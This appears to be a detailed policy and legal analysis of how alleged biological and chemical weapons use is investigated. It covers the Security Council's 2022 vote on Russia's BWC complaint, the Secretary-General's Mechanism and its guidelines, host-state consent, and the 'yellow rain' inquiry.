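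According to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), Russia held two rounds of negotiations on its draft, on 26 and 31 October, with a Council briefing in between. Some members asked for a precise mandate, structure and working methods, since the first Article VI investigation would set a precedent for later ones. Many members did not engage with the text. On 1 November, Russia put the draft forward for a vote without changing it.

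The Council voted the next day in a meeting that lasted 42 minutes. China and Russia voted in favour; France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against; and the ten elected members abstained.

Russia's draft failed because it received only two of the nine votes it needed. The three votes against it came from permanent members, but they were not vetoes. As Security Council Report explains, a permanent member's negative vote counts as a veto only if the proposal otherwise has enough votes to pass. Those three members would have needed a veto only if at least seven of the ten abstaining members had voted for the draft.

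Some of those votes had seemed possible. At the briefing on 27 October, Gabon called for a transparent and impartial inquiry, and Ghana and Kenya signalled that they were open to an investigation, but all three abstained. Ghana had wanted investigations by bodies with international recognition and a mandate, and a temporary committee of the Council's own members did not fit that description. A better-designed commission might have attracted a few more votes, but probably not seven.

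Under a "launch unless blocked" rule, an investigation would go ahead unless a three-quarter majority voted to stop it. The same votes would have let this investigation proceed, because only three members voted against it and twelve would have been needed to block it. States that doubted the evidence would probably have voted differently under such a rule, but blocking the investigation would have required at least nine of the ten abstaining states to oppose it openly. The rule would have favoured Russia in this case, even though most of the Council did not find its accusation credible.

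### Mexico's explanation of vote

Mexico's reasons show that a state can accept the complaint procedure and still reject a complaint. Its representative, Juan Gómez Robledo Verduzco, said that Mexico abstained because Russia had not complied with Article VI, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022). A state that alleges a breach has to provide evidence before the process can proceed, and in Mexico's view Russia had not done so in the debate or in the negotiations on the draft. He added that no commission could realistically set itself up and report within 28 days. He thought the coming review conference would be an ideal place to consider Russia's comments.

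Mexico's objection concerned the evidence threshold, not Russia's right to complain or the Council's power to investigate. Mexico also did not say that Ukraine and the United States had proved their innocence. By the same reasoning, it could support a better-documented complaint, including one against the United States.

Among the other members, Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case", meaning evidence that would justify an inquiry if nobody rebutted it. Norway reviewed the documents attached to the complaint, found that they consisted mostly of Russia's own assertions, interpretations and conclusions, and said that Russia had not shown "probable cause". Brazil said that the conditions for an investigation did not exist at that point. The United Arab Emirates pointed out that members had not agreed on the triggers or methods for using Article VI and said that the Council should be careful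 about setting a precedent.

China took nearly the opposite view. It said the complaint was reasonable and legitimate because Russia's questions from the September meeting remained unanswered. By that reasoning, a state could obtain an investigation whenever it was dissatisfied with the answers to its questions. Ghana's test is easier to defend, but it creates a difficulty for a state with an honest suspicion. The best evidence of a secret weapons programme is usually inside the suspected laboratory, which the complaining state cannot enter, so a high threshold could require that state to prove most of its case before others agreed to investigate.

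The 2022 complaint is a poor test of how high the threshold should be, since members that wanted very different levels of proof found the evidence inadequate. Norway also objected that Russia had written the resolution on its own complaint. In a future case, the Council could have a member with no stake in the dispute draft the resolution, and could agree on the commission's methods before voting. Neither change would require amending the BWC or the Charter.

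### Whether a party to the dispute must abstain

Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the accused, both voted on 2 November. There is a good argument that this broke Article 27(3) of the Charter, which requires parties to a dispute to abstain from decisions under Chapter VI. A complaint under Article VI of the Convention is normally a dispute between states about whether one of them broke the treaty, and Russia's draft did not suggest that the Council would be acting under Chapter VII instead.

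Russia's proposal would still have failed under the rule, because the rule also applies to the accuser. If Russia and the United States had both abstained, the vote would have been one in favour, two against and twelve abstentions.

Requiring parties to a dispute to abstain could decide the outcome in another case. Suppose a state accuses a permanent member, and ten members of the Council vote to investigate, four abstain and only the accused votes against. The accused's vote is a veto, so the proposal fails. If the accused has to abstain, the proposal passes with ten votes. An ally with a permanent seat could still veto the inquiry, because an ally is not necessarily a party to the dispute. For this reason, France and the United Kingdom could have blocked Russia's draft in 2022 even if it had won nine votes.

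The larger obstacle is that the Council hardly ever applies the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain from voting on it. Members abstained for this reason about a dozen times between 1946 and 1960. Argentina did so in 1960, when the Council voted on Israel's abduction of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires. Since then, members have usually voted on their own disputes. France defended the practice in 1976 after vetoing a resolution about its referendum on the island of Mayotte. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine. The Council did not consider before the vote whether Russia had to abstain, though Norway said afterwards that it should have done so.

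The duty to abstain remains in the Charter and states still invoke it, so it is hard to argue that it has lapsed. But it would be hard to enforce, because the Council would first have to determine that a dispute existed and who the parties were. A permanent member could insist that this was a substantive question and veto the determination. It could also argue that the matter was a "situation" with no parties, or that the Council was acting under Chapter VII, where the duty does not apply. Some lawyers think the veto should not extend to these preliminary questions, but the Council has never tested this in a formal vote.

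The United States could have abstained in November 2022 without changing the outcome, cited Article 27(3) and challenged Russia to do the same. That might have started to revive the rule, but it would also have given other states a precedent to use against the United States. All five permanent members have the same reason not to revive it.

Even if states strictly observed the rule, it would help only at the fact-finding stage. If an investigation found a breach and the Council then considered sanctions under Chapter VII, the guilty state would be allowed to vote, and a permanent member could veto the measures. The rule could still make a published finding possible, which might matter to governments deciding on their own response.

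### How the Council ended an inquiry in Syria

The Council keeps control after an investigation begins. In August 2015 it unanimously created a joint investigative mechanism with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. A separate OPCW mission first established whether an attack had taken place. The mechanism's mandate lasted one year, and the Council renewed it for another in November 2016.

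On 24 October 2017, Russia vetoed a further renewal that had eleven votes in favour. Two days later, the investigators reported that the Syrian government was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April, and that the Islamic State group was responsible for a mustard gas attack at Umm Hawsh in 2016. Russia rejected the finding against its ally and criticised the investigators' methods, including their failure to visit Khan Shaykhun.

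On 16 November Russia vetoed an American draft that would have extended the mandate. A rival draft, supported by Russia, would have required changes to the investigators' methods but received only four votes. Japan then proposed a 30-day extension to allow time for negotiations. Twelve members supported it on 17 November, but Russia vetoed it. The mandate expired the same day.

Russia could close the inquiry because the inquiry's mandate had an end date. A fixed-term investigation stops unless the Council votes to continue it, and any permanent member can veto each renewal. Stopping an open-ended investigation would require a resolution, which a permanent member that wanted the investigation to continue could veto. The negative votes in 2017 counted as vetoes, unlike those in 2022, because each of the three drafts had more than the nine votes it needed.

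In June 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. They could continue the work without the Security Council because they already had an inspectorate. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have none, so if the Council ended a biological inquiry, they would have no organisation of their own to take it over.

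### The BWC working group in late 2026

After losing the vote, Russia took its claims to the Ninth Review Conference. It wanted the final document to stress the need for further investigation, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*. The final document, adopted in December 2022, did not mention the allegations, but the conference set up the working group on strengthening the treaty. When explaining their votes in November, Brazil and India had called for a binding verification system, which was the aim of the talks that collapsed in 2001.

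The BWC Working Group can only make recommendations. Its mandate, quoted in its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), requires it to adopt its report by consensus, so any member, including Russia and the United States, can block a recommendation to change the procedures those two countries used against each other in 2022. The group must send the report to the Tenth Review Conference, though members can request a special conference to consider it sooner.

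Progress has been slow. The treaty's annual meetings in 2023 and 2024 could not hold substantive discussions, according to CBW Events (2025). NTI reported that delegates at the August 2026 session moved closer to agreement on a proposed mechanism for reviewing developments in science and technology but remained divided over controls on transfers of biological materials and equipment. Compliance is one of seven areas that the group must cover in the little time left before the review conference, due in 2027.

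In a video message to the group's meeting in Geneva on 7 December 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). Even if the group agrees on a recommendation about verification, the review conference must still decide what to do with it, and a binding system would require further negotiations.

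## The Secretary-General's power to investigate reports of weapons use

A government that suspects a biological attack can bypass the Security Council and report it to the UN Secretary-General, who decides alone whether to send investigators. States do not vote on the decision, so none can veto it. The power covers only the use of weapons, not their development or possession.

### The resolutions behind the mechanism

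The General Assembly set up the mechanism in resolution 42/37 C of 30 November 1987. It asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports from any member state about the possible use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons. The reported use must be one that may violate the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans these weapons in war, or customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The Secretary-General's task is "to ascertain the facts of the matter" and to report the results promptly to all member states, so a state that requests an investigation cannot keep an unwelcome result private.

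In resolution 620 of 26 August 1988, the Security Council encouraged the Secretary-General to investigate such reports promptly, according to UNODA's *Key Documents for the Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use*. The Council also decided to consider "appropriate and effective measures" immediately if anyone used chemical weapons in violation of international law. That commitment does not mention biological weapons, so resolution 620 does not oblige the Council to consider a finding that someone had used them, although it could still act on one.

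Because the General Assembly has already made its request, an investigation needs no further decision from the Assembly or the Security Council. A Secretary-General would probably consult Council members before sending a team, and Jakob and colleagues note that this has happened in the past, but it is a political choice that the law does not require.

Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so resolution 42/37 C could only ask governments to cooperate. However, Article 98 of the UN Charter requires the Secretary-General to perform functions that the Assembly entrusts to the office. The Guidelines and Procedures largely determine how much the Secretary-General must do in a particular case.

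Six experts from Bulgaria, Egypt, France, the Soviet Union, Sweden and the United States wrote that text. They served in a personal capacity, held three informal meetings open to any interested government, and approved the result unanimously in August 1989. In the United Nations' 1989 report, Secretary-General Javier Pérez de Cuéllar noted that the recommendations were the experts' own and that he could not pass judgement on every aspect of their work. The Assembly endorsed the text by consensus in resolution 45/57 C of 4 December 1990.

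### From a report to a decision

Paragraphs 25 to 27 allow any member state with information on possible use to submit an initial report, even if the state does not belong to the BWC. They do not require the state to name a perpetrator.

Only member states can formally report an attack. A hospital, a journalist or a human rights group with evidence of one has to persuade a government to report it, and so does WHO, which is not a member state. Paragraph 31 allows the Secretary-General to use additional information from any other member state, so other governments can strengthen a weak report by contributing intelligence or patient records.

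Under paragraph 26, the report should include information that supports its validity. Paragraph 28 lists three criteria that "may" guide the Secretary-General's decision: how sufficient, conclusive and credible the information is. The guidelines do not define these terms, but a report can meet one criterion and not another. If a government submits genuine video of a drone spraying liquid over a village but has no patients or samples, its information is credible but probably insufficient. Hospital records of forty cases of a disease not native to the region may be credible and plentiful but still inconclusive, since a traveller could have brought the disease in. Conclusiveness is likely to be the hardest criterion for a biological report to meet.

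The Secretary-General may assess the report alone or with expert consultants, whom the office appoints from government nominees. They advise on legal, scientific, military and logistical questions. According to Jakob and colleagues, there were 129 consultants on the list in November 2024, including 59 from the UN's group of Western European and other states. A government that distrusts Western assessments might also distrust advice from this pool, although the Secretary-General chooses whom to consult.

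Under paragraph 30, a state that the Secretary-General asks to clarify its report should reply within 24 to 36 hours. Paragraph 32 sets targets of 24 hours for deciding whether to investigate and a further 48 for dispatching the team, both "if possible". The Secretary-General should begin arranging access at once, without waiting for the team to assemble.

A team should therefore be on its way within 72 hours of a clear report. The text does not explain how the 24-hour limit works when clarification alone may take 36 hours. If the limit starts again once the answer arrives, dispatch could take 108 hours, or four and a half days, even if everyone meets the targets. In practice it can take far longer. In Syria in 2013, five months passed between activating the mechanism and dispatching a team.

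A government that spends weeks debating whether to accuse a neighbour may also lose the chance of an investigation. Under paragraph 33, the Secretary-General may decide against one if technical factors, "such as the passage of time", would prevent an objective attempt to establish the facts.

### How much choice "warranted" leaves

Under paragraphs 32 and 33, a "warranted" on-site investigation should go ahead except in "extraordinary circumstances". This strong presumption applies only after the Secretary-General has concluded that the information warrants an investigation. The criteria for that conclusion are optional and have no minimum. A Secretary-General who wanted to avoid a confrontation with a powerful state could therefore find the report inconclusive, without having to show that the circumstances were extraordinary.

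Paragraph 33 also describes when a team might not go to the site. The Secretary-General may conclude that an investigation is not warranted if clarification leaves uncertainties unresolved or too much time has passed, and the presumption then no longer applies. If an investigation is warranted, the only reason the paragraph gives for not reaching the site is that the Secretary-General cannot ensure the team's safe access. Even then, the Secretary-General should keep following developments in the area and be ready to use any later opportunity to investigate.

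The Secretary-General should always tell the reporting state promptly why no team is going. If the reason is the passage of time or a lack of safe access, all other member states should also be notified and receive an evaluation of the original report. If the reason is inadequate information, the paragraph calls for notifying only the reporting state. Refusals on this ground therefore get the least publicity even though it leaves the most room for judgement, although the reporting state could publish the explanation itself.

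Every provision of the experts' guidelines is a recommendation, and the guidelines offer no appeal if the Secretary-General refuses to investigate. The government that asked for the investigation could seek a General Assembly resolution on its case, but it would need to win a vote. The Assembly adopted such a resolution in 1980 on American allegations about Southeast Asia and Afghanistan.

The Secretary-General probably does not have to investigate every report. Resolution 42/37 C asks the Secretary-General to carry out investigations "in response to reports" and, unlike the guidelines, does not add that they must be warranted. A state could therefore argue that the Assembly wanted an inquiry into every report and left the experts to settle only the method. But the Assembly probably accepted the guidelines' filter when it endorsed them in 1990. Without that filter, any government could have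 UN teams sent to investigate rumours. UNODA also describes the Secretary-General as "authorized to launch" an investigation, which suggests a power more than a duty.

The guidelines thus give the Secretary-General wide discretion in judging the evidence. They give much less support to a refusal on political grounds, since nothing in paragraphs 25 to 33 makes a permanent member's objections or the risk of a diplomatic quarrel a reason not to investigate. But outsiders may be unable to tell whether a refusal was based on the evidence or on politics, particularly if they have not seen the report.

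### What the mandate leaves out

A government that suspects its neighbour of hiding a stockpile or running a secret programme has to go to the BWC or the Security Council instead. Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine was mainly of this kind. The limit also disadvantages the accused, so Ukraine and the United States could not have cleared themselves of running a secret programme by inviting the Secretary-General to investigate.

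An accident at a weapons facility falls outside the mandate too, even if it kills people. The anthrax that caused the 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak escaped from a Soviet military site, and nobody had used it as a weapon. Another government could have complained that the Soviet Union was breaching the BWC, but a report that accurately described the leak would not have met the terms of resolution 42/37 C.

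A state also cannot ask the Secretary-General to find out what caused an outbreak without reporting that somebody may have used a weapon. The word "possible" in the resolution means the state need not be sure, and Jakob and colleagues think the mechanism could cover an attack of unclear origin, including an act of terrorism. But a health ministry with several dozen unexplained deaths may have no reason to suspect an attack. If it makes a report anyway to get expert help, other countries may take the report as an accusation, and it may fail the evidence test.

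### Requests since 1981

The table lists the investigations that Secretaries-General have carried out, including those before the Assembly set up the permanent mechanism in 1987.

| Years | Who asked | Allegation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–82 | United States | Chemical and toxin weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan | Inconclusive |
| 1984–88 | Iran | Iraqi chemical attacks on Iran | Use of chemical weapons confirmed |
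| 1992 | Mozambique | Chemical attack by the rebel movement RENAMO | Inconclusive |
| 1992 | Armenia | Azerbaijan's claim that Armenia had used chemical weapons | No evidence of use |
| 2013 | Syria, France, United Kingdom, United States | Chemical weapons in the Syrian civil war | Confirmed in four cases, inconclusive in three |

The investigations Iran requested are the best evidence that a Secretary-General can act against the wishes of powerful states. Both the Soviet Union and the United States initially opposed an investigation of Iraq's attacks. According to the arms control researcher Jez Littlewood, cited by Jakob and colleagues, the Soviet Union apparently thought that the Security Council should decide when and where to investigate, while the United States hoped Iraq would win the war and was willing to ignore its conduct. Either could have vetoed an inquiry in the Council. Pérez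 de Cuéllar nevertheless ordered several, and his experts found that Iran had been repeatedly attacked with chemical weapons. The Council, Western governments and others later named Iraq as the perpetrator.

The circumstances were favourable, however. Iran had asked for the investigations and much of the evidence was on its own territory, so it had good reason to let the experts in. They were also looking for chemical agents, which are much harder to attribute to natural causes than a naturally occurring pathogen. The findings did not stop Iraq from using chemical weapons, and it admitted using them against Kurds in the Iraqi village of Halabja in 1988.

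The war changed opinion in the Assembly. In 1982, a resolution asking the Secretary-General to investigate possible violations of the Geneva Protocol passed by 86 votes to 19, with 33 abstentions. The Soviet Union and its allies voted against it. In 1987, after extensive chemical attacks and growing public pressure, the Assembly adopted resolution 42/37 C without a vote.

In 1992, Armenia requested an investigation to refute Azerbaijan's allegation that Armenian forces had attacked it with chemical weapons. The UN team found no evidence of chemical weapons. Such a finding cannot prove that no attack took place, but it carries more weight than a denial from the accused government.

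The case is hard to reconcile with the evidence threshold. The guidelines call for an assessment of whether the information is credible, and Armenia maintained that it was not. If the Secretary-General applied the criteria strictly, a weak accusation would fail and the accused state would lose its chance to clear itself. The investigation went ahead, which suggests that the Secretary-General can relax the criteria when the accused state wants an inquiry. This makes sense because the criteria protect states from frivolous accusations, and an accused state that asks for an investigation has waived that protection.

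Mozambique's request, also in 1992, concerned an alleged attack by a rebel group in a civil war. The investigators could not confirm the allegation, but in taking the case, the Secretary-General treated weapons use by non-state groups as part of the mandate.

No Secretary-General has investigated an alleged biological attack, although there has been at least one missed opportunity. When Cuba accused the United States of releasing a crop pest, it called a meeting under Article V of the BWC in 1997. It could have reported the allegation to the Secretary-General and asked for experts to collect field data. Germany hosted a full-scale simulation of a biological investigation in Berlin in 2022. The exercise focused on the participants' teamwork and the experts' training, so it gives little indication of how a Secretary-General would judge an ambiguous report within 24 hours.

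### The dispute over revising the guidelines

Under section G of the Guidelines and Procedures, the Secretary-General should review them periodically with the expert consultants, consider changes that member states propose, and submit revisions to the Assembly if it asks for them. The Assembly encouraged an update in 2006, and in 2007 a group of experts revised the technical appendices, mainly to cover biological investigations better. The main text's rules on standing, evidence and deadlines have not changed since 1989.

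In October 2020 Russia proposed a review of the mechanism through the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, where every UN member has one vote and none has a veto. China, Nicaragua and Venezuela co-sponsored the draft resolution. Much of the text was procedural. It encouraged governments to assess the mechanism and suggest changes, and asked the Secretary-General to report on their views the following year.

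One sentence in the preamble went much further: any report to the Secretary-General from a BWC member "must be considered and addressed in the framework of the Convention". A member government reporting an attack would therefore have had to seek consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. The Council could then have asked the Secretary-General to investigate, but any permanent member could have vetoed the request. Nearly every state belongs to the BWC, so hardly any would have kept a direct route to the Secretary-General.

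The draft was inconsistent, because another paragraph recalled the Assembly's request to investigate reports from any member state. Although a preamble to a non-binding resolution could not have abolished the mechanism, it would have given an accused government a text to cite when arguing that the Secretary-General had no authority to proceed.

Russia had some precedent for giving the Council a role. BWC review conferences in 2006, 2011 and 2016 had invited the Council to ask the Secretary-General to investigate alleged biological weapons use if the Council considered this necessary, and the draft repeated that invitation. But the review conferences had treated a Council request as an additional way to start an investigation, while the sentence in the preamble implied that it was the only way open to BWC members.

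The First Committee rejected the draft and two later versions that dropped the references to the Council and asked only for a review of the guidelines. Jakob and colleagues report these votes.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Role for the Security Council in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 31 | 67 | 63 | Yes |
| 2021 | 31 | 64 | 77 | No |
| 2022 | 30 | 65 | 77 | No |

Iran voted for the 2020 draft as a whole but against the paragraph on the Security Council. It wanted the mechanism to remain independent because it believed Western countries dominated the Council. Iran also had experience to draw on, since a Council vote might well have prevented the inquiries it obtained in the 1980s. Western governments objected to the same paragraph because it would have given the permanent members, including Russia, a veto over investigations.

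Removing the Council from the text won Russia no additional votes. Nicaragua and Zimbabwe submitted the 2021 draft with Russia. The UN Digital Library lists Belarus, China, Comoros, Mali and Venezuela as further sponsors that year, and adds Kazakhstan for the 2022 draft. Yet the number of votes against fell by only two or three from 2020. Abstentions rose, and in both later years more states abstained than voted against. Opponents of a review have never been a majority of the states taking part.

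Opponents had some reason to doubt that Russia had changed its aim. In working papers for BWC meetings in 2021 and 2022, Russia proposed that government experts write procedures for investigations under Article VI, which the Security Council would control. Jakob and colleagues object that this would create a parallel system with different standards and politicise investigations of alleged use. Their objection is good for alleged use, which the Secretary-General can already investigate, but weaker for suspected stockpiles and secret programmes, which the mechanism does not cover. Agreed procedures would also have helped in November 2022, when Council members criticised the lack of procedures for handling Russia's complaint about Ukraine.

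After the third defeat, Russia turned to joint statements, joined by 13 other states in 2023 and 2024 and 16 by October 2025. The *Joint Statement In Support of the Efforts to Strengthen the United Nations* (2025) says that nobody has updated the main text since 1990, although science and technology have advanced since the 1980s and the treaties on chemical and biological weapons face new threats such as terrorism. It asks the Secretary-General to organise a review under section G, "by analogy to the update conducted in 2007". The analogy is imperfect because the 2007 update changed only the appendices, not the main text.

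On 20 October 2026, the Russian foreign ministry published a similar appeal from 18 states, the same 17 plus Algeria. *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes the central demand, a review of the "existing rules and procedures" in the 1989 document. Judging by *中俄等18国发表联合声明* (闫, 2026), in the Chinese outlet Huanqiu, the states' reasons had not changed. The article adds that China, one of the states seeking changes, has nominated experts and laboratories to the mechanism and led tests of laboratories' skills in 2022 and 2024.

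China has been vague in public about which changes it wants. *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate* (Shen, 2025) supports "exploring ways to improve" the guidelines in view of changes in security and technology and the UN's current reform programme. An undated statement by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, from 2009 or later, is more specific, arguing that the mechanism arose from the unusual circumstances of the Iran–Iraq war and "cannot meet the demands of the new situation". In China's view, the mechanism should apply only to alleged use by sovereign states, protect the interests of the state under investigation, and not replace or duplicate existing multilateral verification.

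Limiting the mechanism to weapons use by states would have ruled out the 1992 investigation in Mozambique. It would also rule out investigations of most terrorist attacks, although China has since signed two statements that give terrorism as a reason for a review. The principle against duplication would have little immediate effect on biological cases, because the BWC has no verification system to duplicate. If BWC members created one, or agreed on procedures for Article VI, China could argue that the Secretary-General should leave such cases to those members.

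Governments that oppose a revision have replied that only the Secretary-General may start one, that the guidelines work as they stand, and that Russia is trying to undermine trust in them. The first argument is much weaker now that the 18 states are addressing the Secretary-General directly. The second is better supported for chemical cases than for biological ones, for which the guidelines have been used only in exercises. Still, the 2025 statement does not identify any provision that new science has made unworkable. The rules on who may report, how to weigh the information and how quickly to decide do not depend on laboratory methods, and the Secretary-General can update the technical appendices without reopening those rules.

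Suspicion of Russia's motives rests mainly on the 2020 draft and the BWC working papers, and it is a reasonable ground for caution. The Assembly endorsed the guidelines by consensus in 1990, and today's members might not agree again to let any state report an attack and one official decide whether to investigate. A Secretary-General could limit a review to the appendices, as in 2007, but the 18 states would probably regard that as a refusal. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will probably make the decision.

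## When the host state must consent

The Secretary-General can open an investigation without the accused government's permission, but investigators need the host state's permission to enter the country. Refusing entry keeps the team out but does not block the inquiry, though the two are easily confused.

### Four kinds of consent

A state can consent to the opening of an inquiry, to the entry of a team, and to the team's work at particular sites or with particular samples. It can also consent in advance by joining a treaty that provides for inspections.

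Opening an inquiry seldom requires the host state's consent, because officials in New York or Geneva can read reports, appoint experts and write to governments without entering the country. The host and the accused may also be different states, as when Iran asked for investigations of Iraqi chemical attacks in the 1980s. The Secretary-General consulted Iraq before appointing specialists in 1984, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Mission Dispatched by the Secretary-General* (1986), but he did not need its consent to send them to Iran.

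International investigators nearly always need the host state's consent to enter and investigate, because a state has exclusive authority over its territory. A government can refuse consent at any stage, as China did when it rejected a second phase of WHO's COVID-19 studies.

A team admitted to the country may still be unable to do its work. In a biological case it might need to see patients and their records, draw blood, collect soil or dead animals, and take the samples abroad for analysis. The UN Guidelines and Procedures recommend that the host let the team move freely, interview anyone it considers necessary and carry its samples out without a customs inspection. The host may appoint an observer to accompany the team, provided this causes no delay, and may receive duplicates of the samples. However, the team must settle the details of its programme with local authorities after it arrives,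 which gives a reluctant government a chance to bargain over access to each hospital.

The host also controls the scene before the team arrives, so if it is the accused, it has custody of much of the evidence against it. Under the guidelines, the Secretary-General should ask the host to secure the site, preserve any remains of munitions, keep samples from casualties and identify witnesses.

A state that has not agreed to inspections in advance has the right to refuse them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have agreed by treaty, so a member that turns inspectors away breaks a commitment. The table shows when the host must consent under each route that could apply to a biological event.

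| Route | Opening an inquiry | Entry | Sites and samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO request for verification | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| BWC Article VI | Not needed | General promise to cooperate | Not specified |
| Secretary-General's Mechanism | Not needed | Needed | Needed, though the guidelines recommend full access |
| Security Council decision under Chapter VII | Not needed | Not needed if the Council requires access | Depends on the Council's terms |

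### The 1991 declaration and paragraph 23

The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Fact-finding by the United Nations* (1991, resolution 46/59) sets out the general rule for UN missions. Paragraph 6 requires a state's "prior consent" before a fact-finding mission is sent to its territory, subject to the relevant provisions of the UN Charter. The declaration also encourages the Secretary-General to consider missions on his own initiative, so the consent rule applies to entry and not to the decision to undertake fact-finding.

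Consent was one of the issues to settle in drafting the UN's 1991 declaration on fact-finding, as Finland's representative noted in a debate that year. The Soviet Union had for decades opposed UN fact-finding that the Security Council could not veto, according to Dorn's *Keeping Watch for Peace* (1995). The declaration gave the Secretary-General a wide mandate to monitor threats to peace, but it let each government refuse entry to his staff.

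Under the UN Charter, the exception to the requirement for host-state consent applies mainly to the Security Council. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Article 25 obliges members to carry out the Council's decisions. The Council can therefore require a state to admit investigators, while the General Assembly and the Secretary-General can only ask.

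Several other paragraphs are meant to make refusals less common. A state should answer a request for entry without delay and "endeavour to follow a policy of admitting" UN missions. If it refuses, it should keep the decision under review, but it has to give reasons only "if it deems it appropriate". The 2022 American proposal for the IHR was stricter and would have required a state to explain a refusal. Once admitted, a mission should have access to all relevant places and people, and the host should not apply local laws in ways that hinder it.

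The declaration is a General Assembly resolution, so it does not bind states. This weakens the consent rule less than the paragraphs that favour investigators, because the consent rule restates a right that states already have as sovereigns. The paragraphs that favour investigators have no comparable support in general international law.

Under paragraph 23 of the Guidelines and Procedures, all member states "should grant rapid access" to the Secretary-General's experts if he asks, and the UN should call on them not to refuse an investigation. The host state's consent is still required, because the guidelines are recommendations and the Assembly's endorsement did not make them binding. Article 98 of the Charter requires the Secretary-General to carry out the Assembly's tasks, but it places no matching duty on the host.

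BWC members went a little further in 1991, when they promised to cooperate fully with the Secretary-General's investigations. The promise is in a conference document, not in the treaty itself, but a member that refused entry would have to explain why it was breaking it.

### Investigating from outside

If a team cannot safely reach the site of an alleged attack, the guidelines recommend that the Secretary-General determine whether a neighbouring country willing to admit the team may have evidence. If so, he should start an investigation there, following the same procedures as for an on-site one.

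Investigating from outside the host state works best when people or contaminated material have crossed the border. Refugees can describe what they saw, and doctors can examine them. An infected traveller might carry the pathogen, so a laboratory could study its genome without a sample collected in the host state. Anthrax would be harder to investigate from outside, because it rarely spreads from person to person and the patients might all be in hospitals that the team cannot visit.

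If no neighbour will admit the team, or the expert consultants think work there would add little, the Secretary-General should evaluate the information and any samples the reporting state has supplied. His report should make clear that nobody could verify this information.

The main problem with samples that the investigation team did not collect is proving where they came from. A laboratory can identify the bacteria in a vial but usually cannot show that the sample came from the site of an attack. The guidelines therefore give the most weight to samples that team members collected themselves and kept in their custody throughout. A government that has been attacked may have no choice but to send its own samples, but a government that wants to fabricate an attack can also send samples.

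### "Yellow rain"

The inquiry of 1981 and 1982 into American allegations about Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan took place almost entirely outside those countries, before any guidelines for such an inquiry existed. The main allegation was that Soviet-backed forces were spraying villages with a poison that fell as sticky yellow drops, which refugees called "yellow rain". In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, said the poison was trichothecenes, toxins made by moulds.

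The General Assembly requested an investigation in December 1980 by 78 votes to 17, with 36 abstentions (Tucker 2001, *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy*). Vietnam, Laos, Afghanistan and the Soviet Union were among the opponents, according to the National Defense University in Washington. Their votes could not prevent the inquiry, but Laos and Vietnam denied the experts access to the alleged attack sites.

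Democratic Kampuchea, the Khmer Rouge government that still represented Cambodia at the UN, did invite the experts to the scene in May 1981 (Democratic Kampuchea 1981). But Vietnam had driven it from power after invading in 1978, so its consent could not guarantee access to places that Vietnamese forces controlled. In a civil war or under occupation, investigators may need permission from whoever controls the territory as well as from the government that the UN recognises.

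The experts instead went to Pakistan and Thailand, where they interviewed refugees and medical staff, took blood and urine, and received samples that people said came from the conflict areas. The US Mission to the United Nations' cable *Report on UN Chemical Weapons (CW) Experts* (1982) reproduces their conclusions. They could not say that the allegations had been proved, but they also could not disregard "circumstantial evidence suggestive of the possible use" of some toxic chemical in some cases.

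This result was partly due to the refusal of access. The experts could not collect samples or munition fragments in the conflict areas, and they could not establish beyond reasonable doubt that the yellow powder described in the written submissions came from places that had been attacked. They found no chemical warfare agent in most of the samples they received or collected. One sample of granules, supposedly used to poison food, contained the highly toxic substance carbofuran, but it was probably a commercial product and nobody could establish where it came from.

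The experts also examined most of the alleged victims too late to find any signs specific to a chemical attack. Two refugees from the Hmong, a highland people of Laos, said the powder had fallen on them only two weeks earlier. Their skin complaint turned out to be a fungal infection at least three months old, and blood tests found no trichothecenes. The Thai authorities invited the experts to two villages where a yellow substance had appeared in February 1982, but the experts were not in the country until October. They did not consider this timely access, even though the host was willing.

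The yellow material later turned out to have a natural explanation. In January 1982 a scientist at a British defence laboratory found that a sample consisted mainly of pollen. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that laboratories in several countries examined at least 100 samples under the microscope and found mainly pollen in every one. In 1984 Meselson and two bee specialists watched large numbers of wild honeybees in Thailand shower an acre or more with yellow faeces. The spots looked the same as those refugees had handed in as poison.

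The toxin findings were harder to settle. British, French and Swedish laboratories failed to confirm the trichothecenes that two American university chemists had reported, and nobody ever recovered a munition fragment contaminated with the toxins. Supporters of the allegation replied that many samples had sat on a shelf for months before testing. According to Tucker, an American naval researcher found that trichothecenes could disappear from a leaf's surface in less than a week. Both sides had reason to regret the lack of early access, because a team in Laos could have compared spotted leaves with others nearby, examined patients within days and searched for munitions.

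Barry Erlick, an American defence intelligence analyst, thought the Soviet Union had taken only "a nominal risk" because it could block the UN investigation. He assumed that toxin attacks had occurred, which later evidence makes unlikely, but he was right about the incentives of a guilty government. If it refuses entry, the report will probably be inconclusive, which harms the government less than confirmation of an attack would. An innocent government has more to lose by refusing. Laos and Vietnam kept out the people best placed to discover that the yellow spots were harmless, and two decades later the United States had still not withdrawn the charge.

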